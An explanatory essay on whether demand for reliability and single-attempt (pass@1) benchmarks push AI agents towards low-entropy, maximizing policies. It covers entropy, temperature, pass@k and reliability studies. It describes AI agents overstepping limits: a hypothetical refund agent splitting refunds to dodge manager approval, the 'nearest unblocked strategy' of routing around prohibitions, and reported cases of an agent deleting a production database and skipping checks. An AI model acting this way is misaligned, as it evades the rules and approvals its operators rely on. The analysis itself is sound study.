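# Whether user demand for reliability and pass@1 benchmarks reward low-entropy AI policies

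## The question and what low entropy means

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce their output partly by chance, so two identical requests can get different wordings or different answers. When a model runs as an agent, calling software tools and acting over many steps, the same request can also lead to different actions. Businesses that buy these systems mostly want less of that variation. For example, a customer-service agent should handle the same complaint the same way each time. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, score one attempt per task, so a model gets no credit for succeeding on a second try.

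These two pressures could produce either a maximizer or a rule-follower. A maximizer picks whichever available option ranks highest on a stable objective, however small the lead. A rule-follower chooses according to norms or instructions and need not rank outcomes at all. Both can be fully dependable in ordinary use, but they behave differently when getting around a rule would bring a slightly better result, so it matters for AI safety which one emerges.

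Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The argument linking user demand for reliability and pass@1 benchmarks to maximizers is that a reliable system has low entropy, and a low-entropy system is a maximizer. Whether this argument holds depends largely on what has the low entropy.

### Policies, temperature and greedy decoding

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software then samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model's *policy* is the probability of each possible output or action in a given situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

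*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart. Picture a stick of length one, cut into pieces, with one piece per token and each piece as long as that token's probability. Wherever the dart lands, that piece is the next token. *Temperature*, written T, resizes the pieces before the throw. In the usual formula, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, a token i with score z_i gets the probability

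p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

This is the softmax function. A temperature T of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one evens the probabilities out. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. This limit is *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

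In theory, greedy decoding gives the same output every time, but real inference software introduces slight variation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that when four models were rerun on 6,596 phrasings of school mathematics problems with identical greedy settings, between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed from right to wrong or back.

The entropy of a policy is

H = −Σ p log p

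where the sum runs over everything the policy might produce. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always produces the same thing has an entropy of zero. A fair coin has 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and n equally likely outcomes have log n, the most that n outcomes can have.

### Entropy of words and entropy of decisions

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop that doesn't allow them after the return window closes. When a customer asks for a late refund, the agent always refuses, but it has 1,000 equally likely ways of wording the refusal. Its *text entropy*, the spread over exact wordings, is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Its *decision entropy*, the spread over answers or actions that differ in substance, is zero.

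A second agent can write only two sentences, one granting the refund and one refusing it, and it chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. Its text entropy is 0.69 nats, a tenth of the first agent's. Anyone who judged predictability by wording would prefer this agent, but no shop would want it because it decides refunds at random.

Because the full wording of an answer determines the decision, text entropy equals decision entropy plus the average entropy of the wording given the decision. Decision entropy therefore can't exceed text entropy, but text entropy can be arbitrarily large even when decision entropy is zero.

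*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) turned this distinction into a measurement called semantic entropy. If a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1, the entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Combining the two answers that mean the same thing lowers it to 0.33. In practice, the method samples several answers, uses a second model to check which pairs entail each other, groups those together, and computes the entropy over the groups.

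The grouped measure, semantic entropy, also predicts errors better than ordinary entropy over token sequences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compared the two on 30 combinations of model and task in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. On a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy averaged 0.691.

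Someone still has to decide which differences count. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a broadcaster's digital service was launched, some of its answers gave only the year and others the exact date. Their method treated these as two meanings and flagged the model as unsure, although nothing was wrong. For the refund agent, it makes sense to count differences in the amount paid out, which is part of the decision, but not in the apology that goes with it.

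The entropy that researchers report during training can also mislead. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the common definition of policy entropy, which averages H for each next-token choice over all the tokens in a set of responses. This measures text entropy per token, which can understate or overstate how much the meaning of the responses varies. For example, a 500-token reply to a refund request might have no randomness except at one word, where the model picks "approved" or "declined" with equal probability. The average is about 0.001 nats per token, which looks like near-certainty even though the decision is random. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tracks both semantic and token entropy. For mathematics problems, it treats two responses as equivalent when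 they reach the same final answer.

### Entropy over actions, and across phrasings

An agent makes decisions in sequence, so entropy can also be measured over whole sequences of actions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking up information in several articles. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 distinct action sequences and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in between. All four models now have stronger successors. Different sequences often led to the same answer. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took much the same path every time and was wrong every time.

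It also matters where in the sequence the variation occurs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared repeated runs of six models on 19 tool-using tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the choice and order of tools scored 0.87, and the arguments passed to those tools scored 0.69. In the shop example, such an agent would reliably call the refund tool but less reliably enter the same amount.

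Counting distinct sequences treats two runs as different even if one only adds a harmless step. It also compares actions taken in different situations, because runs no longer face the same situation once they diverge. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by merging identical situations across runs and comparing only the actions taken from the same one. It estimates the probability that two runs reaching the same situation take the same action there. This probability is Σp², which equals exp(−H₂), where H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order two, a close relative of H.

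In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated household was told to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. At the start, five of ten runs looked around the room and five went straight to a countertop, giving an agreement score of 0.44. All ten later reached the same second countertop, and their actions matched from then on. Every run succeeded, which shows that an agent can have entropy over its actions without having any over whether it completes the task.

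Ma and colleagues also faced the question of what counts as the same decision. In the household simulation, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of all steps, so a comparison that ignored the destination would have hidden most of what the agent was deciding. In another environment, where agents call app APIs, comparisons that ignored the calls' arguments predicted success slightly better than those that included them.

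All of this concerns repeated runs of one identical request, but customers word the same request differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which ought to have the same effect. A policy is a set of probabilities for a given situation, and a reworded request is a new situation for the model. If the refund agent always refuses customers who write "I want my money back" and always pays customers who write "please refund me", its decision entropy is zero for either phrasing. Across a customer base that uses the two phrasings equally often, the decision has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as a coin toss, and all of it comes from wording that should be irrelevant.

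Lowering the temperature doesn't reduce variation across paraphrases, so *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) proposes decoding each paraphrase greedily and recording what share of the responses agree with the most common one. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, so any remaining disagreement comes from the model itself. Variation from paraphrasing can be larger than variation from sampling. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The standard deviation of their scores averaged 0.09 across ten identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. The ratio may not carry over from scoring models to customer-service agents, but the two kinds of variation are clearly separate.

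### Scoring one attempt and scoring many

Suppose an agent succeeds at some task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Three scores are in common use:

- *pass@1*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is p.
- *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- *pass^k* (say "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed, is p^k.

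A benchmark averages these scores over its tasks. If a task has a success rate p of 0.9 and k is 8, pass@8 is 1 to seven decimal places and pass^8 is 0.43. Even a task with a 99% success rate has a pass^8 of only 0.92.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, which simulates customer-service work where an agent must follow a shop's or an airline's rulebook. They reasoned that pass@k suits jobs like coding, where tests can pick out a good solution from many attempts, but a customer gets only one conversation. To estimate pass^k, they run a task n times and take the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. GPT-4o, the leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

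An average success rate hides how much success varies between tasks. If each retail task had had the same 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure of 25% means that the model succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others. The same pattern appears in coding. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 real software problems. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every problem had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. An agent with a pass@1 of about one third could therefore have that chance of success on every task, or it could reliably solve a third of the tasks and almost never solve the rest. Real agents are a mixture of the two.

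Papers and leaderboards nevertheless usually report pass@1, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that it is often estimated from a single run per task. None of the three scores measures entropy, so what kind of policy does well on each is a separate question.

### Why a hundredth of a point matters

The softmax formula works for any set of scores, including the values of different courses of action. The table below shows how often an agent choosing by softmax takes an option worth 1.01. In the second column, the only other option is worth 1.00. In the third, there are 999 other options, all worth 1.00.

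| Temperature | Against one rival | Against 999 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 95.7% |
| Hard maximizer | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.1 the extra hundredth barely registers. At 0.001 it settles nearly everything.

If the extra 0.01 comes from a slightly better hotel price, there is no problem. But a shop might require a manager's approval for refunds above $100, and the agent could gain the 0.01 by getting around that rule, splitting a $120 refund into two of $60 to close the ticket a little sooner. A hard maximizer splits the refund every time. Noise is a poor safeguard when there are only two options, because the noisy agent also splits the refund more than half the time. The two agents differ more when splitting is one of a thousand roughly equal options. The noisy agent then chooses it about once in 900 tries, while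 the maximizer still chooses it every time.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the AI alignment reference Arbital, describes the general version of this worry. When programmers forbid a maximizer's favourite option, it picks the most similar option that the prohibition doesn't cover. In the entry's running example, the AI's goal is human happiness. When the programmers penalize giving people heroin, the AI turns to cocaine, and when they penalize all the known drugs, it starts looking into a new one. The problem arises when an agent selects actions by their consequences, the world is too rich for anyone to list all the similar options, and the agent lacks a complete specification of what people value. The agent will choose a workaround even if it is only slightly better than the permitted alternative.

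Arbital's companion entry, *Non-adversarial principle*, argues that nobody should run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt us, even if we expect it to find none. An agent that pursues every gain, even one of a hundredth, is searching for a way around any rule that deprives it of that much.

### The argument and its rival

The argument that reliability breeds maximizers has three premises:

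1. Users and benchmarks reward consistent success.
2. Consistent success requires a low-entropy policy.
3. A low-entropy policy takes the highest-valued option, however small its lead.

If all three hold, users and benchmarks reward agents that take the highest-valued option no matter how small its lead, whether or not anyone intended this.

The first premise has some support because customers want the same treatment from one day to the next and the benchmark allows a single attempt. The second has some support from arithmetic, since p^k stays close to 1 only if p does, and from a correlation. In Mehta's experiment, the models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where ten runs produced at most two distinct action sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they produced four or more. Harder questions account for much of that gap. The bottom half of the softmax table shows the third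 premise.

"Low-entropy" in the second premise could refer to wordings, decisions, action sequences or behaviour across paraphrases, and the argument works only if the third premise uses the term in the same sense. The third premise also assumes that the scores being sharpened are values. That is true by construction in the table, but a language model scores tokens, and whether a token's score tracks the value of what it leads to is an empirical question about how the model acquired that score.

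On the rival view, the pressure exists, but buyers and benchmarks favour agents that adhere consistently to norms. These agents follow their instructions every time, even when the rules occasionally prevent them from finishing a task. An agent that always waits for the manager's approval and an agent that always splits the refund both have a decision entropy of zero.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, allows for such agents when discussing whether economic pressure favours maximizers of a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). Grace imagines a machine built from a huge number of "if X, then Y" reflexes. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become a more thorough maximizer. Grace also offers as minor evidence that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules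 to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Grace thinks the incentives are mixed. People want goal-directed systems because they can work out for themselves how to reach an objective, and a full maximizer does this better than a collection of reflexes. But a maximizer is also harder to use without causing damage if its owner can't specify exactly what they want. Grace guesses that the market will settle on systems between the two, which give users much of what they want without side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefits.

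## What users and buyers ask for when they ask for reliability

When people complain that an AI system is unreliable, they usually mean that it gets things wrong. They may also mean that it ignores instructions, that they can't tell which of its answers to trust, or that the same request gives different results. Only the last of these is directly about entropy, so evidence that users want reliability doesn't by itself show that they want low-entropy policies.

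### What users and builders report

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) is the largest study of users. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users and asked whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their hopes or values. Anthropic then used Claude to sort the answers, assigning each person every category that applied. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%.

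Anthropic's description of the unreliability category covers invented facts, inaccuracy, fake citations and so much checking that using AI becomes pointless, but it doesn't mention answers that change from one run to the next. One respondent had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong, and an AI that made the same mistake every time would have been just as annoying. The sample leaves out anyone who had already given up on Claude because of its mistakes.

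Businesses that build agents on these models have similar priorities. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Of the 86 survey respondents whose systems were in production or pilot use, 38% ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance includes robustness and the ability to handle more users as well as reliability, so the share for reliability alone is unknown. Pan and colleagues define reliability as consistent correct behavior over time, so an agent that is consistently wrong does not count as reliable.

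*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), defines reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within intended bounds. It proposes a profile for each deployed agent, stating how much the agent may do without approval, where it operates, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. An agent that fails a safety requirement can't get a profile, even if its average performance is high. This definition leaves room for variation inside the bounds. One example in the draft is an agent that monitors trades, closes low-scoring alerts with a written reason and escalates any alert about a restricted security. It could word its reasons differently every day and still meet the standard.

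Well-known failures also often involve broken rules or wrong information. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They also describe an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages. Greater repeatability would not have helped if the systems had repeated these mistakes.

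### How people react when answers disagree

Researchers have studied inconsistency itself less. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, both a single GPT-4 answer to a question and sets of ten answers, in varying order. They found no statistically significant differences in trust, though with so few participants they could have detected only a large effect. In interviews, some participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that frequent disagreement would reduce their trust, but also felt that the differing answers made the model seem knowledgeable.

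Other experiments concern contradictory statements. In the first part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual questions, and one participant trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. The second part tested contradictions within a single response, which is a different problem from variation between runs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a similar experiment. Inconsistency made participants rely less on a fictional model, but they still gave the same answer as the model 62% of the time when its response was inconsistent, compared with 75% overall.

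Many users may not expect the same question to get different answers. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant for the first time. Participants commonly believed that repeating a question later would get the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed. They expected a reworded question to get a different answer, and often blamed their own wording when Copilot failed to find what they wanted.

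### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University separate these demands more fully than the surveys do. They draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics. The last column of the table shows whether an agent would automatically do well if it did exactly the same thing each time it got the same request.

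| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Does exact repetition guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar actions and similar cost when a task is rerun | Yes |
| Robustness | Little loss of accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request | No |
| Predictability | Stated confidence that matches the success rate and is higher for successes than for failures | No |
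| Safety | Obeying constraints, and limited harm when the agent breaks one | No |

The main consistency metric is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its score on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average over tasks. A task that the agent completes half the time scores 0, one that it completes 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that it always completes scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1. This is deliberate, because Rabanser and colleagues want to measure consistency separately from accuracy. A business can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks more easily than around one that might fail any of them.

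The average also equals (2a − 1)² + 4V, where a is the agent's accuracy and V is the variance of its success rate between tasks. An agent with 60% accuracy scores 0.04 if it has a 60% chance of completing each task, and 1 if it always completes the same 60% of tasks and never completes the rest. When p comes from only five runs, luck raises the score, so an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

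A less accurate agent can be more consistent. Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* is a leaderboard of 13 agents on simulated customer-service tasks. One agent has 32.1% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.69, while another has 78.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.50. The less accurate agent is more consistent largely because it fails many tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues later corrected a mistake in an early description of outcome consistency, so the scores may have changed.

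Outcome consistency doesn't measure decision entropy either, because it depends only on whether each run passed. If the refund agent handles the same request five times and fails each time by making a different mistake, its outcome consistency is 1. An agent that always splits a $120 refund to avoid the manager's approval also scores 1 if the checker tests only whether the customer got the money.

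The other consistency metrics measure how the agent worked. One compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of the actions. A third metric falls as time, cost and other resource use vary more between runs.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere can't make up for broken rules.

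### What the Princeton tests found

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which now have stronger successors. It tested them on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

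Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, though outputs still vary somewhat at that setting. The researchers also tried five paraphrases of each task, injected faults into tool calls with 20% probability, changed data formats, and asked agents after they finished how confident they were. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the agents had broken any constraints.

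Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but performed them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as the tasks got harder, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

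Some other parts of reliability improved more. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, and the newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well. Rewording a request still caused trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a very different search.

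Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately trained for calibration and safety, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their methods secret. If demand did shape these models, it affected rule-following more than repeatability. But better rule-following could partly be a by-product of greater skill, since an agent that is better at arithmetic will refund the wrong amount less often.

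### Demands that low entropy doesn't meet

When only one decision is acceptable, users who ask for the right decision every time are also asking for zero decision entropy. For example, a shop that never allows late refunds wants its agent to refuse all of them. In such cases, demand for reliability does reward low-entropy policies, but several of the other demands are not demands for low entropy.

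Customers who want the same treatment however they word a request aren't asking for low entropy as such. The metric for robustness to rewording is accuracy on paraphrased requests divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A refund agent that always pays on one phrasing and always refuses on another can score badly, even though it has no decision entropy on either. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every phrasing scores 1, even though it acts randomly.

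The compliance metric is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no constraint. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder and the booking change goes through, so nobody is harmed, but the agent has still broken the rule. A maximizer concerned only with completing this request would have no reason to do the check. The metric therefore favors the rule-follower in this case, and it doesn't penalize an agent for varying among permitted actions. Compliance scores on the leaderboard ranged from 67% to 99%.

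Users also want to know when an agent is likely to fail. An agent that gives the same wrong answer every time and reports 95% confidence doesn't help them know this. Semantic entropy predicts errors by checking whether sampled answers disagree, and some of Swoopes and colleagues' participants made the same check by eye. Lower entropy can remove this warning sign, because a model that always gives the same answer shows no disagreement even when it is wrong.

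Some inconsistency comes from unclear requests. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the automatic checker required, the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5.

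Feedback during the task helped more. Kimi's figure reached 63% when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong and allowed up to five retries. These gains are partly artificial, because real users don't have a checker's code to consult when they write instructions. But they suggest that some apparent randomness comes from an agent choosing between reasonable interpretations of a vague request. An agent that always chose the same interpretation would be more consistent, but it would fail every user who meant something else. An agent that asked what they meant would serve these users better.

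A reliable agent could still be a maximizer. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's intentions. Of the four dimensions, safety is the most likely to expose such an agent, but only if the test includes the rule that the agent breaks.

### Demand for variety

Users sometimes want variation rather than consistency. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft of the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan remark that a creative writing assistant would be terrible if it produced the same story every time. The full paper makes the same point about brainstorming tools, and adds that an agent that can try several routes to a solution may handle unexpected obstacles better than one that follows a fixed plan.

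It is hard to tell how many users want varied output. In Anthropic's interviews, 5.6% of people hoped above all that AI would help them with creative expression. When asked what AI had already done for them, 17.2% described it as a thinking partner, a category that includes brainstorming. Both groups would plausibly dislike repetitive output, but the interviewer didn't ask about it.

There is little direct evidence that users complain about sameness. Sameness isn't among the 13 most common concerns in the Anthropic study, although one respondent in the Netherlands worried about AI built for "ads, spying, and bland output". There is slight evidence that variation can be useful outside creative work. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) cites a study in which conflicting AI outputs improved people's understanding but lowered their opinion of the AI's abilities.

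Current products give varied answers, whether or not users ask for variety. In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026, *Ask Again*) sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that call for a list. They asked each product every question 50 times from each of two countries, for a total of 60,000 responses. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. One question about board games drew 105 different items from a single product over 50 runs.

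Answers to subjective questions varied more than answers to objective ones, which is roughly what users might want. There are many good board games, for example, and someone who asks for a recommendation twice may welcome a new one. A maximizer with a fixed ranking of games would put the same one first every time, even if it scored only slightly higher than the next. The products as a whole don't behave like that, but web searches and other parts of the software may cause some of the variation, so this result doesn't show how the underlying models choose.

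### How strong the selection has been

Demand for reliability can only shape AI systems if buyers act on it. AI sales grew quickly over the 24 months in which Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in consistency, so most buyers can't have made consistency a condition of purchase. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents, and that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week, after human review.

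That review is one reason buyers can tolerate inconsistency. A programmer can reject a poor suggestion, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is how coding assistants became widely used despite their unreliability. Many businesses also work around inconsistency by limiting what their agents can do. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows with a largely predetermined structure. Some agents could only read data, and others needed approval at critical steps. Buyers therefore depend on the software and staff around the model for much of the reliability they need.

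Buyers also have limited ability to reward a more consistent model. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed generally tested the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever worked best for their task. They could choose a model for its consistency this way, but the three big providers had similar overall reliability in the Princeton tests. Three quarters of the teams had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback, comparisons between live versions and similar methods. These methods may miss modest differences in consistency.

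Ordinary users have even less information, because a chatbot normally shows them one answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. People who don't check an answer are unlikely to request it five times and compare the results. If they blame their own wording when a request fails, as Seymour and colleagues' participants often did, they have little reason to switch products.

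Businesses clearly push for one kind of consistency, which is that an agent should keep working when its model changes. Some of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) lists instability after model updates among six challenges in building software-engineering agents. A company can meet this demand by continuing to offer the old model, even if its output is highly random.

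Consistency may be hard to achieve, so slow progress doesn't prove that demand is weak. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues note that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern.

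The pressure will probably grow as businesses remove human reviewers, because an unattended agent's mistakes take effect immediately. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for both consistency and safety before deploying an agent. An agent that always split refunds to avoid the manager's approval could pass the consistency test, and it would fail the safety test only if someone had included a rule against splitting refunds.

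## What single-attempt scoring rewards

Most buyers can't measure consistency, but developers compare their models on published scores, usually pass@1. The argument's second premise is that consistent success requires a low-entropy policy. Whether pass@1 supports this premise is largely a question of arithmetic, because the formula for a score determines which policies can reach the maximum.

### Why some deterministic policy is always among the best

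Suppose a checker gives each output y a mark r(y), which is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a policy produces y with probability π(y), its expected pass@1 on the task is

Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over every possible output. This score is linear in the policy. Moving one percentage point of probability from a wrong output to a right one always adds 0.01, whatever the rest of the policy looks like.

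When a score is linear, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. Choosing outputs at random amounts to picking at random among several deterministic policies. The expected score is the average of their scores, so it can't be higher than the best of them. The same is true of agents that act over many steps, provided they remember what has happened so far, because such an agent could make its random choices before it starts by drawing a complete plan for every situation it might meet.

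A deterministic policy can share the maximum score with policies that vary their answers, though. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that when a task has several correct outputs, every policy that produces only correct outputs gets the maximum score. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores 1, and so does one that divides its probability among the correct answers in any proportions. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker marks outputs right or wrong and training raises the average mark, which is the same quantity as pass@1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same result and describes the score as completely flat across these policies.

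The refund agent's 6.9 nats of text entropy, from having 1,000 ways to word a refusal, therefore do not lower its score. Decision entropy doesn't always lower the score either. If a traveller misses a connection and the checker accepts any of three later flights, an agent that picks among them at random still scores 1. Pass@1 penalizes probability on wrong outputs, so a perfect score requires zero decision entropy only when a single decision is right. Many benchmark tasks meet that condition. A mathematics problem, for example, usually has one final answer.

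Requiring repeated success also doesn't reward a policy for repeating the same correct output. On a single task, pass^k is the total probability of all the correct outputs, raised to the power k, so it doesn't depend on how the policy divides that probability among them. An agent that succeeds eight times in eight different ways still gets full marks for pass^8.

Correct outputs have the same expected score if all of them are certain to pass. But suppose a checker accepts one phrasing of a correct answer 99% of the time and another 98%. The best policy then always uses the first phrasing, so with an imperfect checker, even text entropy can slightly lower the score.

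Other considerations favour spreading probability over several correct outputs. Lochab and colleagues consider a policy that can't adapt when some correct outputs stop working. In the worst case, giving every correct output an equal share keeps the most probability on those that still work. For example, when one airline's system goes down, an agent that always rebooks through it fails every time, while an agent that splits its bookings evenly between three systems fails a third of the time. A benchmark in which nothing breaks doesn't measure this advantage.

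### When the right answer is uncertain

The discussion so far assumes that the policy can put all its probability on correct outputs. Often a model can't identify the correct output, and then the scores diverge.

Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, and the model's credence, or degree of belief, is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The policy says A with probability x on each attempt. If the credences are accurate, the expected scores are

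pass@1 = 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x)

pass@2 = 0.6[1 − (1 − x)²] + 0.4[1 − x²]

pass^2 = 0.6x² + 0.4(1 − x)²

| Probability of saying A | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Pass@1 rises linearly with the probability of answering A, so the best policy always answers A. A policy that answers A 60% of the time, matching its credence, scores eight points lower. Under pass@2 that policy is best, because a second attempt helps only if it differs from the first. Mixing answers lowers the score more under pass^2 than under pass@1, because pass^2 requires both attempts to be correct and two different answers can't both be right.

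These patterns hold for larger k. Pass^k is a convex function of the policy, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so its highest point is always at one of the ends. The best x for pass@k satisfies

x / (1 − x) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/(k−1))

which gives 0.55 for three attempts and 0.51 for eight. With many attempts, the agent does best to try both answers about equally often.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version, for any number of candidate answers, in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They assume that answers the model is more confident in are at least as likely to be right as those it is less confident in. From this, they derive upper and lower limits on the probability the best policy gives its most likely answer. Both limits fall as the number of attempts grows, and the lower limit approaches 100% as that number approaches one.

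They also give an example with two problems. One model always solves the first problem and never solves the second, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Another model has only a 10% chance of solving either problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, but with seven or more attempts it scores higher than the first model, and its score approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

The difference also appears in trained models. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) compared models trained for pass@1, pass@4 and pass@8 and found that each score was highest for the model whose training target was closest to it. The model trained for pass@1 fell further behind as the number of attempts in the test increased.

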